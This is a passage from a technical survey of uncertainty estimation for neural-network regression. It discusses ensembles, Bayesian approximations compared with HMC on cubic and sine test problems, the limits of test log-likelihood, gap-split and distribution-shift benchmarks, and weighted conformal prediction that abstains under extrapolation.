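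In the sine example, suppose the second member were a tanh network that levels off at −0.5. At x = 10 the members would predict −8 and −0.5. The average would be −4.25 and the spread 3.75, so the error would be about 1.1 times the spread instead of 21 times. The error is close to the spread here because the true value is not far outside the range of the predictions. With one hidden layer, predictions grow no faster than a straight line for any of the seven activation functions, so a true function such as x² would eventually be far outside that range.

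Stoyanova and colleagues compared the method with five other ensembles on 20 synthetic and five real datasets. They drew the synthetic test inputs from wider ranges than the training inputs. They report that the method beat every other ensemble on 13 of the 25 datasets. On a synthetic function with five inputs, its log-likelihood was −1.8 nats, compared with −15.0 for an anchored ensemble and −96.9 for a deep ensemble. But the deep ensemble did better on the naval data (2.27 compared with −1.91). On one function with ten inputs, the mixed ensemble had the best score, −78.5 nats, which still indicates very overconfident predictions.

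### Bayesian and frequentist readings

Under the Bayesian reading, the members are approximate samples from the posterior, and averaging them approximates the predictive distribution. D'Angelo and Fortuin object that separate training does not guarantee samples from the posterior. If members of the one-weight model minimise the squared error plus the usual penalty, they all end at the most probable weight, 0.5, so their spread is zero even though the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. In a real network, members can end at different peaks of the posterior, but their spread need not match the uncertainty around each peak.

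Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true.

Under the frequentist reading, the spread shows how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate two sources of this variation, different training data and different random choices during training. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so it captures only the variation from random choices. Jain and Bates imitate new data by randomly reweighting the existing points. They prove for classification that, if the model can represent the truth, the resulting estimate of function uncertainty approaches the Bayesian one as the dataset grows.

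Jain and Bates compared the variation from data with the variation from random choices in image and text classification. The variation from data was 11% as large on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on skin images, which had only 900 training examples. Deep ensembles gave 84% to 98% of the variation from random choices and ranked test inputs in nearly the same order. These results support using ensembles to measure function uncertainty for large datasets, although the experiments did not test regression.

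A straight-line model is the opposite extreme. The squared error has a single minimum, so every starting point leads to the same line and the ensemble has no spread. All the uncertainty, including the 0.22 at x = 10 in the example with 20 observations, comes from the data. Bagging would recover most of it, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider bagging a good source of diversity in this case.

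Under both readings, the type of network is fixed. In the sine example, ReLU networks trained on new data between 0 and 2 from new starting weights would still make predictions that eventually follow straight lines outside that range.

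## One-dimensional test problems: cubics and sine waves

The members of an ensemble can share an error that their spread does not show, and researchers need a problem with a known true function to detect it. With one input, a single plot can show the true function, the prediction and the error bar. The networks are also small enough for researchers to compute a reference posterior with HMC. Many papers on error bars therefore include a cubic or a sine wave.

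Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested probabilistic backpropagation on a cubic in 2015. In 2019, Foong and colleagues used a noisy sine with two clusters of inputs, and Yao and colleagues used a cubic with a gap in the data and a sine wave with almost no data in the middle. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested predictions outside the training range on x sin x, which Detlefsen and colleagues had used earlier.

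| Problem | True function | Noise variance | Training inputs | Test region | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | x³ | 9 | 20 in [−4, 4] | plot, including inputs beyond the data | HMC, by eye |
| Two-cluster sine | sine wave | 0.01 | two separate clusters | plot, including the gap | HMC, by eye |
| Cubic with a gap | 0.1x³ | 0.25 | 80 in [−4, −1] and [1, 4] | 200 points in [−4, 4] | HMC, with scores |
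| Sparse-middle sine | −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) | 0.04 | 80 in [−6, −2] and [2, 6], 2 in [−2, 2] | 200 points in [−6, 6] | HMC, with scores |
| Growing sinusoid | x sin x | grows with x | 1,000 in [0, 10] | 200 points in [10, 15] | true function, by eye |

### The 2015 cubic

Hernández-Lobato and Adams used PBP to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, making 40 passes over the 20 points. They plotted the mean prediction with a band of three standard deviations on either side, next to the same plot from 30,000 HMC samples. They judged that PBP and ordinary backpropagation performed similarly, and that both were much closer to HMC than variational inference was.

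An ordinary network has no function uncertainty, so if it came as close to HMC as PBP did, the comparison was probably based on the mean predictions rather than the width of the bands. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about PBP's error bars.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) still uses the cubic. It trains on inputs in [−4, 4], with noise only between −2 and 2, and treats wider bands beyond the data as a sign that the method captures function uncertainty. But bands can widen and still miss the true curve. If a ReLU network leaves the data at x = 4 along a line with the correct slope of 48, and its standard deviation grows by 14 per unit of distance, the cubic eventually rises above its bands.

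| x | True value | Prediction | Error | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 112 | 13 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 216 | 160 | 56 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 512 | 256 | 256 | 56 | 4.6 |

A plot that stops at 6 would show the true curve just inside the model's band of two standard deviations, but extending the plot to 8 would show the same model clearly failing.

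### The noisy sine with two clusters

Foong and colleagues fixed the noise at its true value and gave every method the same prior and tanh network, so any difference from HMC had to come from the approximation. They also left the noise out of the plotted error bars, which made it easy to see when the bars failed to widen in the gap.

The earlier results for HMC, linearised Laplace and independent weights come from this problem. A fourth method, variational inference with a single Gaussian over all the weights, allowed correlations between them and so restored the wider error bars in the gap, but it made them slightly too wide at the data. For ReLU networks, Foong and colleagues used the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network as a second reference, to confirm that the model itself allows the widening.

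### The sinusoid beyond its edge

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori added two kinds of noise to x sin x, one constant and one proportional to x. The noise standard deviation grows by about half between x = 10 and x = 15, so a good model has to continue both the curve and the noise. They compared a single network that predicts a mean and a variance with four methods that also estimate function uncertainty:

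- an ensemble of five networks
- Monte Carlo dropout
- DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units
- Flipout, a form of variational inference

Each method was trained with the usual Gaussian loss and, separately, with a variant called β-NLL. The usual loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so points with high predicted variance have little effect on the predicted mean. β-NLL gives those points more weight by multiplying each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance (here, the standard deviation).

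Beyond x = 10, the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant noise level, while the single network's noise estimate correctly kept rising. Dropout and DropConnect gave too much function uncertainty inside the training range. The ensemble's function uncertainty beyond the training range was small with the usual loss and larger with β-NLL. The loss is computed only on training points, so changing the weight given to those points changed the function uncertainty in a region with no training data.

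Flipout's function uncertainty was low with the usual loss and fell further with β-NLL. In a separate test on images of faces, it was zero. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori suspect this is because Flipout reduces variance during training. A more likely cause is that they disabled the prior, which removes the KL term. The objective is then the average fit over the weight distribution, which can't be better than the fit of the best single set of weights, so it favors shrinking the distribution to a point.

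Chen and Yu (2026) use the same curve in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, which compares Bayes by Backprop, DropConnect and ensembles. In their synthetic experiments, the sampled models could agree closely on a wrong mean while overestimating the noise. The total error bar can hide both errors, because the overestimated noise widens it where function uncertainty is missing.

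Neither study of this sinusoid had an exact posterior to compare with, so the plots cannot show how wide the function uncertainty should have been. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* had the same problem with its own noisy sine. It measures how strongly function uncertainty correlates with the sparsity of the training inputs, and illustrates the limits of this measure. One limit is that dividing all the function uncertainties by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

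### Eleven posteriors on two curves

Yao and colleagues made the most complete comparison with HMC on such problems. Every method used a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, an N(0, 1) prior on each weight, and the true noise variance. They ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

Besides PBP, dropout and an ensemble of 500 networks, the comparison includes Bayes by Backprop, which treats weights as independent, and black-box α, which replaces the KL divergence with another measure. Matrix Gaussian, normalising flows and hypernetwork can represent correlations between weights. SGLD and SGHMC sample using random batches of data. In the table, "width" is the average width of the 95% intervals.

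| Method | Cubic: log-likelihood | Cubic: width | Sine: RMSE | Sine: log-likelihood | Sine: coverage | Sine: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | 0.85 | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| PBP | −0.25 | 2.01 | 2.92 | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | 2.33 | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| Black-box α | −0.48 | 3.21 | 1.86 | −5.41 | 0.78 | 6.57 |
| Matrix Gaussian | −0.34 | 2.45 | 1.70 | −26.69 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
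| Normalising flows | −0.30 | 2.04 | 1.11 | −13.85 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hypernetwork | −0.34 | 2.31 | 1.32 | −12.55 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | 1.45 | −5.99 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | 0.90 | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | 0.86 | −3.60 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | 1.18 | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |

On the cubic with a gap, PBP had the best log-likelihood, and its intervals were much narrower than those from HMC. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which alone gives a 95% interval 1.96 wide. PBP's intervals averaged 2.01 wide, which implies a function standard deviation of only about 0.1, compared with about 0.6 for HMC.

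Every method covered 100% of the test values on this problem, which suggests that the test targets contained no noise. PBP's log-likelihood supports this, since a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.12 scores about −0.25 on noise-free targets and would score about −0.75 on noisy ones. With noise-free targets and a good mean prediction, an interval as wide as the noise contains almost every target, so neither coverage nor log-likelihood could penalise PBP for its missing function uncertainty.

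Average interval width can also be misleading. Bayes by Backprop gave slightly wider intervals on average than HMC, yet Yao and colleagues describe its variance as too low. Both can be true if its intervals are too wide where there is data and too narrow in the gap.

The methods differed clearly on the sparse-middle sine. PBP's intervals were again hardly wider than the noise alone (0.81 compared with 0.78), and they covered 32% of the test values. Its mean prediction also failed, with an RMSE of 2.92, which is worse than the roughly 2.3 from always predicting the average of the true function. Dividing PBP's squared error of 8.5 by twice the noise variance gives 107, which accounts for almost all of its log-likelihood.

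Yao and colleagues say nearly all the methods fit well where data were plentiful, but that is hard to reconcile with PBP's RMSE. If all of PBP's errors lay in the middle third of the test region, its RMSE there would be about 5, but the true function stays between −2.4 and 0.3 in that third. PBP probably also fit poorly in some regions with plenty of data, so its score reflects a failed fit as much as a narrow error bar.

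The ensemble's coverage of 0.84 was close to the 0.86 from HMC, and both were below 0.95. The ensemble's log-likelihood, however, was 5 nats lower than HMC's. Coverage counts near and distant misses equally. If the 16% of points outside the ensemble's intervals explain its log-likelihood, each lowered it by roughly 40 nats, which corresponds to an error of about nine standard deviations.

The methods with correlated weights were not consistently closer to HMC. Yao and colleagues think the true posteriors lacked the particular patterns these methods can represent. For the cubic, they fitted a Gaussian that included all the correlations between weights directly to the HMC weights, and its predictions still had a very different mean and variance from HMC's. Starting three of the methods from the average HMC weights changed little, so bad starting points do not explain the results.

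### When a wrong posterior scores higher

PBP's better score on the cubic is an instance of a general problem with test log-likelihood. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, explain it with the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log \hat p(y)\right]=\text{constant}-\mathrm{KL}\left(P\,\|\,\hat p\right)$$

where P is the true distribution of the data and p̂ the model's predictive distribution. Test log-likelihood estimates the left side, so it measures how close the predictions are to the truth. It does not measure how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one. The two can differ because the exact posterior, computed from limited data, may itself give predictions far from the truth.

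For example, the cubic 0.1x³ stays within 0.1 of zero in the gap, so a smooth curve through the gap is almost exactly right. The table gives the log-likelihood of a noise-free test value, assuming a function standard deviation of 0.1 for PBP and 0.6 for HMC, each combined with the noise standard deviation of 0.5.

| True value | Narrow error bar | Wide error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean prediction | −0.25 | −0.67 |
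| 1.5 away from the mean prediction | −4.57 | −2.52 |

The exact posterior allows for functions that bend in the gap. The researcher happened to choose a test function that does not, so the extra width only lowers the score. If the true function were drawn at random from the exact posterior, HMC would have the best expected score, because log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. A single test curve cannot reliably show that advantage.

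Deshpande and colleagues found that the score can also favour error bars that are too wide. They fitted a Bayesian straight line to ten points generated by a model of the same form. Approximations to the posterior with inflated variances got significantly better test scores than the exact posterior. In another example, the noise grew with x but the model assumed it was constant. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the best test score gave −0.29 to 1.99, so someone who chose it for its score could not have concluded that y rises with x.

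A worse prediction can also get a higher log-likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from sin 2x and fitted two Gaussian processes. One had a periodic kernel and a noise variance fixed far too high, at 1.6. It recovered the curve with an RMSE of 0.36. The other had a distance-based kernel and reverted to a flat line, with an RMSE of 0.74, but its log-likelihood was substantially higher.

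They still consider test log-likelihood a good measure when the goal is to predict new data. To check whether an approximation has found the posterior, they suggest comparing it with a reliable reference, such as long sampling runs or a model with an exact solution. On a problem with one input, that means comparing the width of the error bar with HMC's at each x.

### Why PBP looked good in 2015 and poor in 2019

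The two evaluations of PBP differ in several respects, and neither paper varied these one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences from the set-ups.

The best-supported explanation is that the papers tested different regions. The 20 inputs in the 2015 paper covered the whole training interval, and its plot showed predictions beyond the edges, where PBP's error bars do widen. The 2019 tests covered the gap between clusters of inputs on either side of zero, where the limit on variance for independent weights applies.

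The treatment of the noise and the prior also differed. In 2015, PBP estimated both variances from the data, starting from priors worth 12 observations, while Yao and colleagues fixed the prior at N(0, 1) and the noise at its true value. Over-counting the data may therefore have partly helped in 2015. After PBP scales the cubic's targets to variance 1, the true noise variance is about 0.015, but its prior is centred near 1. If the 20 points are counted once, even a perfect fit leaves a noise standard deviation of about 16 on the original scale. Counting them 40 times lowers the estimate to about 4, close to the true value of 3. When the noise is already known, repeated passes only shrink the function uncertainty.

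The 2015 experiment ran PBP for 40 passes over the data, while Yao and colleagues ran each method until convergence. PBP counts the data again on every pass, so it has no stable posterior to converge to. Its updates also get smaller as the variances shrink, so it loses the ability to correct a poor fit. A small fixed noise variance makes this happen sooner, because each point counts as strong evidence from the first pass. This could explain why PBP failed to fit the sine wave with sparse data in the middle, which the limit on gap variance does not explain.

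Hernández-Lobato and Adams compared plots by eye, using a cubic whose values run from −64 to 64 over the training range. Yao and colleagues computed scores and plotted curves that span a few units. An error in the width of the uncertainty band that is obvious on their plots may be too small to see on a plot of the cubic.

### Four methods on one curve

In a more recent comparison, on the curve where Haußmann and colleagues measured coverage, a Gaussian process, a conformal network, a Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble gave much the same predictions and 95% bands inside the training interval. Outside it, they differed visibly, and each band reflected its method's assumptions.

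Besides coverage, they examined the pull, which is the error of a prediction divided by its stated standard deviation. Inside the training interval, the pulls were centred on zero with a spread of about 1, as they should be. When the test set included points outside that interval, the pulls became broader and distorted for all four methods.

How large such a failure appears depends on the share of test points outside the training interval. Suppose a method covers 95% of the values inside the interval and 40% outside. Its overall coverage would be 89.5% if a tenth of the test points lay outside and 67.5% if half did. Researchers should therefore report scores for the two regions separately.

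### Many curves instead of one

A method can do well on a single curve by chance, so *NOMU* used ten functions with one input, including a cubic, a step and three sine waves. In each of 500 runs per function, a method received eight points at random positions between −1 and 1. The points had no noise, so all the uncertainty was about the function.

The paper sets out five requirements for this uncertainty:

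- It is never negative.
- It is zero at noise-free training points.
- It grows with distance from them, including in gaps.
- Distance depends most on the input features that matter for the prediction.
- It vanishes wherever the amount of data grows without limit.

*NOMU* reports that established competing methods often fail some of these requirements. Monte Carlo dropout gave tube-shaped bands that did not narrow at the training points. Deep ensembles gave bands of somewhat arbitrary shape, sometimes with very different widths at the two ends of the range for no clear reason. Hyper deep ensembles, whose members also differ in their training settings, sometimes gave zero uncertainty in a gap in the data and high uncertainty at a training point.

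The paper's own method trains a second network output to be near zero at the training points and large everywhere else. It was the only method to rank first or second on every function, partly because its loss enforces the properties that the paper requires. The scores use the best possible multiplier for each method's error bars, so they measure the shape of the bands but not their absolute width.

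The rankings changed with the function. On one measure that compares coverage with width, the Gaussian process came first on the cubic and fourth on one of the sine waves, while dropout came first on two sine waves and third on the cubic. A paper that showed only one of these curves could have ranked the established methods in almost any order, depending on the curve it chose.

*NOMU* therefore added a test with 200 functions, each drawn from a Bayesian network with random weights. Averaged over many such functions, the log-likelihood measures, up to a constant, how close a method comes to the exact posterior under that prior. This removes the problem that Deshpande and colleagues describe, because functions that bend in a gap now occur as often as the prior implies. The paper's method scored best on this test too. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) also uses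 random functions, adding a quadratic with random coefficients to sin 4x and removing the data between −0.5 and 0.5. The sine has a period of 1.57, so the gap covers almost two thirds of a cycle.

### The researcher's choice of continuation

Comparing a method with HMC on these problems can reveal a failed approximation, and plots can reveal an error bar with the wrong shape, but neither can show which continuation of the data is right. Even a perfect match with HMC shows only that a method has computed what its prior and data imply. In the sinusoid problem, x sin x keeps oscillating between x = 10 and x = 15 because Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori chose that function. The same 1,000 training points could have come from a curve that flattens at x = 10, and a tanh network would then look good. Aguilar and colleagues make the same point with the sine and its Taylor polynomial.

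Results with one input may also be a poor guide to problems with many inputs, where training points lie much farther apart. In the random-function test in *NOMU*, which used eight training points per input, the new method led the Gaussian process by 0.57 nats with one input and by 0.04 with five.

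## Tests on held-out regions of real data

Real datasets have many inputs and a target that no researcher designed. To test predictions outside the training range on such data, researchers hold out one region of the input space, train on the rest, and compare the predictions in the held-out region with the known true values.

### The gap split

In 2019, Foong and colleagues built a test with held-out regions from nine of the ten datasets that Hernández-Lobato and Adams had used for probabilistic backpropagation. For each input, they sorted the points by that input's value and held out the middle third. This gives one gap split per input, so the energy dataset has eight and the naval dataset has 14.

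The table gives average test log-likelihoods in nats for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Variational inference, correlated weights | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
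| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |
| Laplace with sampled weights | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 |

The ordinary network and variational inference with independent weights scored within a nat of the best method on random splits, but both failed badly in the gaps. If the ordinary network learned about the same noise level on both kinds of split, its errors in the gaps were typically about 14 times its predicted standard deviation on energy and 23 times on naval. With ReLU units, the naval scores were even lower, at −886 for the ordinary network and −1,962 for variational inference with independent weights. The theorems for one hidden layer limit that second method's variance in a gap.

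Linearised Laplace lost far less. Foong and colleagues conclude that it was the only method that did well on random splits and avoided catastrophic results in the gaps. The claim about the gaps is generous for the naval data, where it lost 22 nats per test point. The two methods with positive scores in the naval gaps scored about 3 nats lower than linearised Laplace on random splits. For well-calibrated Gaussians, a score 3 nats lower corresponds to a standard deviation about 20 times as large, so these two methods may have avoided very low scores in the gaps only because their error bars were wide everywhere.

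On the other seven datasets, linearised Laplace and independent weights scored about the same. Even on energy, the ordinary network averaged −104.53 nats with a standard error of 62, which suggests that the gaps in a few of the eight inputs caused most of the loss.

### What a gap in one input removes

A gap split removes every point whose value of the chosen input falls in the middle third, which leaves an empty slab in the input space. If the target does not depend on that input, the split removes little useful information. The slab can also be narrow compared with the usual distance between points. In the earlier example of 1,000 points spread over ten inputs, a cube had to be half the range wide to hold one point on average, but the slab is a third of the range wide.

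Real inputs often depend on each other, so a gap in one input can also remove data across the ranges of others. The naval data form clusters, so the split can remove whole clusters. A gap in one input can even require extrapolation in another. Suppose one input runs evenly from −1 to 1 and a second input is 1 minus its square. Holding out the middle third of the first input removes every point where the second is above 0.89, so the test points lie outside the training range of the second input.

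The split may also leave the gap partly filled. If an input takes only a few distinct values, the cut can fall among points with the same value, leaving some of them in the training data. The test points always have training points on both sides along the chosen input, so the split does not deliberately test predictions outside the training range.

### Gap splits and the Bayesian last layer

Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, ran the same gap splits on ReLU networks with a Bayesian last layer, which they call the neural linear model. They compared several ways to train the hidden layers:

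- Ordinary training, followed by Bayesian regression on the last layer's features.
- Maximising the marginal likelihood, with a penalty on large hidden weights.
- Maximising the marginal likelihood with a prior on the noise variance as well as on the output weights. They either learned the settings of these priors along with the network or chose them by a search on validation data.

The table gives the log-likelihoods for two hidden layers of 50 units, after tuning.

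| Model | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −6.55 | 5.70 | −61.22 |
| Last layer added after training | −5.89 | 6.65 | −41.73 |
| Marginal likelihood, penalty on weights | −95.79 | 8.58 | −12,294.53 |
| Marginal likelihood, noise prior, learned settings | −4.22 | 8.61 | −5.84 |
| Marginal likelihood, noise prior, searched settings | −3.87 | 7.96 | −2.29 |

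Two of these models scored almost the same on random splits of the naval data, 8.58 and 8.61, but their scores in the gaps differed by more than 12,000 nats. Ober and Rasmussen explain that maximising the marginal likelihood over so many hidden weights tends to overfit and push the noise variance towards zero. The penalty on weights evidently did not prevent this, but the prior on the noise variance probably helped.

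Tuning changed the results of ordinary networks just as much. With one hidden layer, a tuned ordinary network scored −4.06 in the energy gaps and −12.06 in the naval gaps, better than linearised Laplace in the 2019 paper by Foong and colleagues. With default settings, the same type of network scored −239 and −271. Ober and Rasmussen used the original splits, so the size of the failure depends on the training settings as well as the method. The two-layer models with a noise prior were more stable, scoring between −1 and −7 on both datasets with or without tuning.

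Ober and Rasmussen also tested Monte Carlo dropout without tuning. With one hidden layer, it scored 2.46 in the naval gaps but −20.71 in the energy gaps. Ober and Rasmussen suggest that exact inference over some of the weights can be better than approximate inference over all of them. The gap results support this for models with a noise prior, but on random splits without tuning, these models could do much worse than variational inference. On the wine data, for example, the two-layer model with a noise prior and learned settings scored −13.20, compared with −0.98 for variational inference.

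### Three levels of shift in engineering data

Engineers often need predictions outside the range of their data, such as the strength of concrete older than any tested specimen. Lawal and colleagues chose a variable like concrete age for each of seven datasets and split the data into training and test sets in three ways.

The mildest is a random split. In the soft shift, each data point goes to the training set with probability

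$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

where z is the shift variable, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A point one standard deviation below the average has an 82% chance of entering the training set, and a point one above has an 18% chance. Both sets cover the whole range, but the test set contains mostly high values. In the hard shift, all points up to a threshold are available for training, and all points beyond it are test data.

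| Dataset | Target | Training data in the hard shift | Test data in the hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | strength | up to 28 days old | older | 3.6 times |
| Energy | heating load of a building | glazing area up to 25% | 40% | 5.6 times |
| Power plant | electrical output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Yacht | hull resistance | Froude number (scaled speed) up to 0.35 | above 0.35 | 70 times |
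| Naval | compressor wear | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Jet engines | remaining life | one type of fault | a new type of fault as well | 1.4 times |
| Air quality | carbon monoxide | before December 2004 | from December 2004 | 2 times |

The last column shows how much the typical prediction error grew from the random split to the hard shift. The first five hard shifts are extrapolations. In the last two, the training and test inputs overlap, but the relation between inputs and target changes. For example, winter conditions and ageing alter how a cheap air sensor responds to carbon monoxide. The soft shift for the engines also differs because fault type is not a number, so its training set includes a random fifth of the engines from the group with the new fault.

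Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods. Several rely on decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes and predict a constant in each. NGBoost uses trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation. Quantile methods use trees or a network to directly predict the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of targets should fall. Conformalised quantile regression then uses calibration data to widen or narrow this band, much as split conformal prediction uses it to build a band around a single prediction. The team ran each method with five random seeds and tuned it only on data from the training side.

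The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The intervals should cover 0.95 of the test points. The worst group is the subgroup of test points with the lowest coverage, such as the oldest concrete. Width is a fraction of the target's full range.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
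| Bayes by Backprop | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
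| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered points only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

With random splits, the conformal methods' intervals contained about 95% or more of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, all 11 methods that always give a finite interval averaged well below that. Average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and outputs changed. Coverage tended to fall more where the predictions worsened more (rank correlation 0.74).

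Lawal and colleagues compared the intervals using the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Under hard shift, no method scored best on more than two of the seven datasets, which is good evidence against choosing one method as safe for extrapolation. Average ranks ran from 4.4 for the quantile forest to 7.9 for NGBoost, and a statistical test found no systematic difference in ranks (p = 0.63). This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good because, as Lawal and colleagues acknowledge, a test on seven datasets could easily miss a real difference.

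Users may get little warning before coverage drops, as in the air-quality data. On held-out hours from before December, the four methods that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month had coverage of 0.93 to 0.97. From December to March, coverage was only 0.69 to 0.74 for the Gaussian process and 0.86 to 0.93 for conformalised quantile regression.

Conformal intervals can also fail without any shift if calibration points are too closely related to training points. The engine dataset has many measurements per engine, so when Lawal and colleagues drew calibration rows at random, some came from engines the model had trained on. The model's errors on those rows were too small. Coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst group.

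### Why the intervals failed

A tree predicts the same constant everywhere beyond its last split, and its prediction interval does not change either. On the energy data, the quantile forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 for buildings with 40% glazing, the value it had learned for 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The prediction intervals from tree-based methods covered 2% to 4% of the test values on this dataset and none on the yacht data. Conformal calibration did not help because it uses errors from the region where the constant was right.

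Trees still had the smallest errors on average under hard shift. Their root mean square errors were about 0.18 to 0.19 of the target's range, compared with 0.36 for the deep ensemble and 0.39 for the quantile network. A network that extrapolates in a straight line can make much larger errors than a tree that predicts a constant. On the energy data, though, the straight line was more accurate, and the ensemble predicted 24.5.

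The width of a Gaussian process's intervals beyond the training data depends on its kernel. On the naval data, the kernel exp(−d²/2) with fitted distance scales gave intervals that reached full coverage because they were twice as wide as the target's range. Tuning replaced this kernel with one for rougher functions, which cut coverage to 0.80 and the width to 1.39 times the range. On the energy data, a similar change of kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

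The deep ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they still covered only 0.60 of the test values. Lawal and colleagues suggest that multiplying the widths by a constant might recover some coverage, though they did not test this. The constant would have to come from data beyond the training range, because the ensemble already covers 0.96 on random splits and a factor fitted there would be close to 1.

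### Why tuning did not carry over

Lawal and colleagues compared 280 pairs of tuned and default models, one for each combination of eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds. They tested whether the improvement in Winkler score from tuning, measured on validation data from the training side, predicted the improvement on test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 for random splits, 0.40 for the soft shift and 0.04 for the hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned model beat the default in 49% of cases.

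The average combines large changes in both directions. The tuned kernel made the conformal Gaussian process's score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data. Validation within the training region cannot show which kernel suits the region beyond it, just as cross-validation could not reliably distinguish the sine from its polynomial.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for a shift in the inputs. Each calibration point receives a weight w(x), the probability density of its input among the test data divided by the density among the training data. In practice the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Training it requires the test inputs but not their targets.

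The method then finds the error that 95% of the total weight does not exceed. The total includes the test point itself, whose error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. Its share of the weight is

$$\frac{w(x_*)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x_*)}$$

If the test point has more than 5% of the combined weight of the calibration points and itself, no finite error is large enough, and the method returns an infinite interval. Lawal and colleagues call this abstaining.

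Under the soft shift, abstention depends on how many calibration points carry substantial weight. If k calibration points each have the same weight as the test point and the rest have none, the test point's share of the total is 1/(k + 1), so the method abstains when k is below 19. Lawal and colleagues measure this number with an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It was 7 for the yacht data, where the method abstained on 76% of soft-shift points, and 12 for the energy data, where it abstained on 54%. On the four datasets with an effective size above 120, it abstained on at most 1%.

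Poorly estimated weights did not cause the abstentions. The soft shift has a known formula, so Lawal and colleagues could repeat the calculation with exact weights on six datasets. The method then abstained on 28% of points, compared with 26% when it used estimated weights.

Under the hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of the test points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. In those five, the training inputs have zero density at every test point, so the true weight is infinite. The classifier returns a large finite number instead, which usually still exceeds the limit. On the naval data, the method abstained on every point even though the effective sample size was 86, because a test point can have a far larger weight than any calibration point.

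### Is abstaining a success?

Lawal and colleagues consider abstention the right response to extrapolation, because the calibration errors give no information about errors in the new region. The alternative, conformalised quantile regression on the same fitted model, produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 56% of the time on average under hard shift. An engineer is better off knowing that no interval is available than relying on one that is wrong almost half the time. After an abstention, the engineer still needs a safety margin, a new measurement or a human review.

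High coverage on answered points is weaker evidence than it seems. The guarantee for weighted conformal prediction counts an abstention (an infinite interval) as covering the true value, so a method that abstained on 97% of points and missed all the others would satisfy it. On the concrete data, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 97% of the hard-shift points and covered only 0.67 of the rest. There were about eight answered points per seed.

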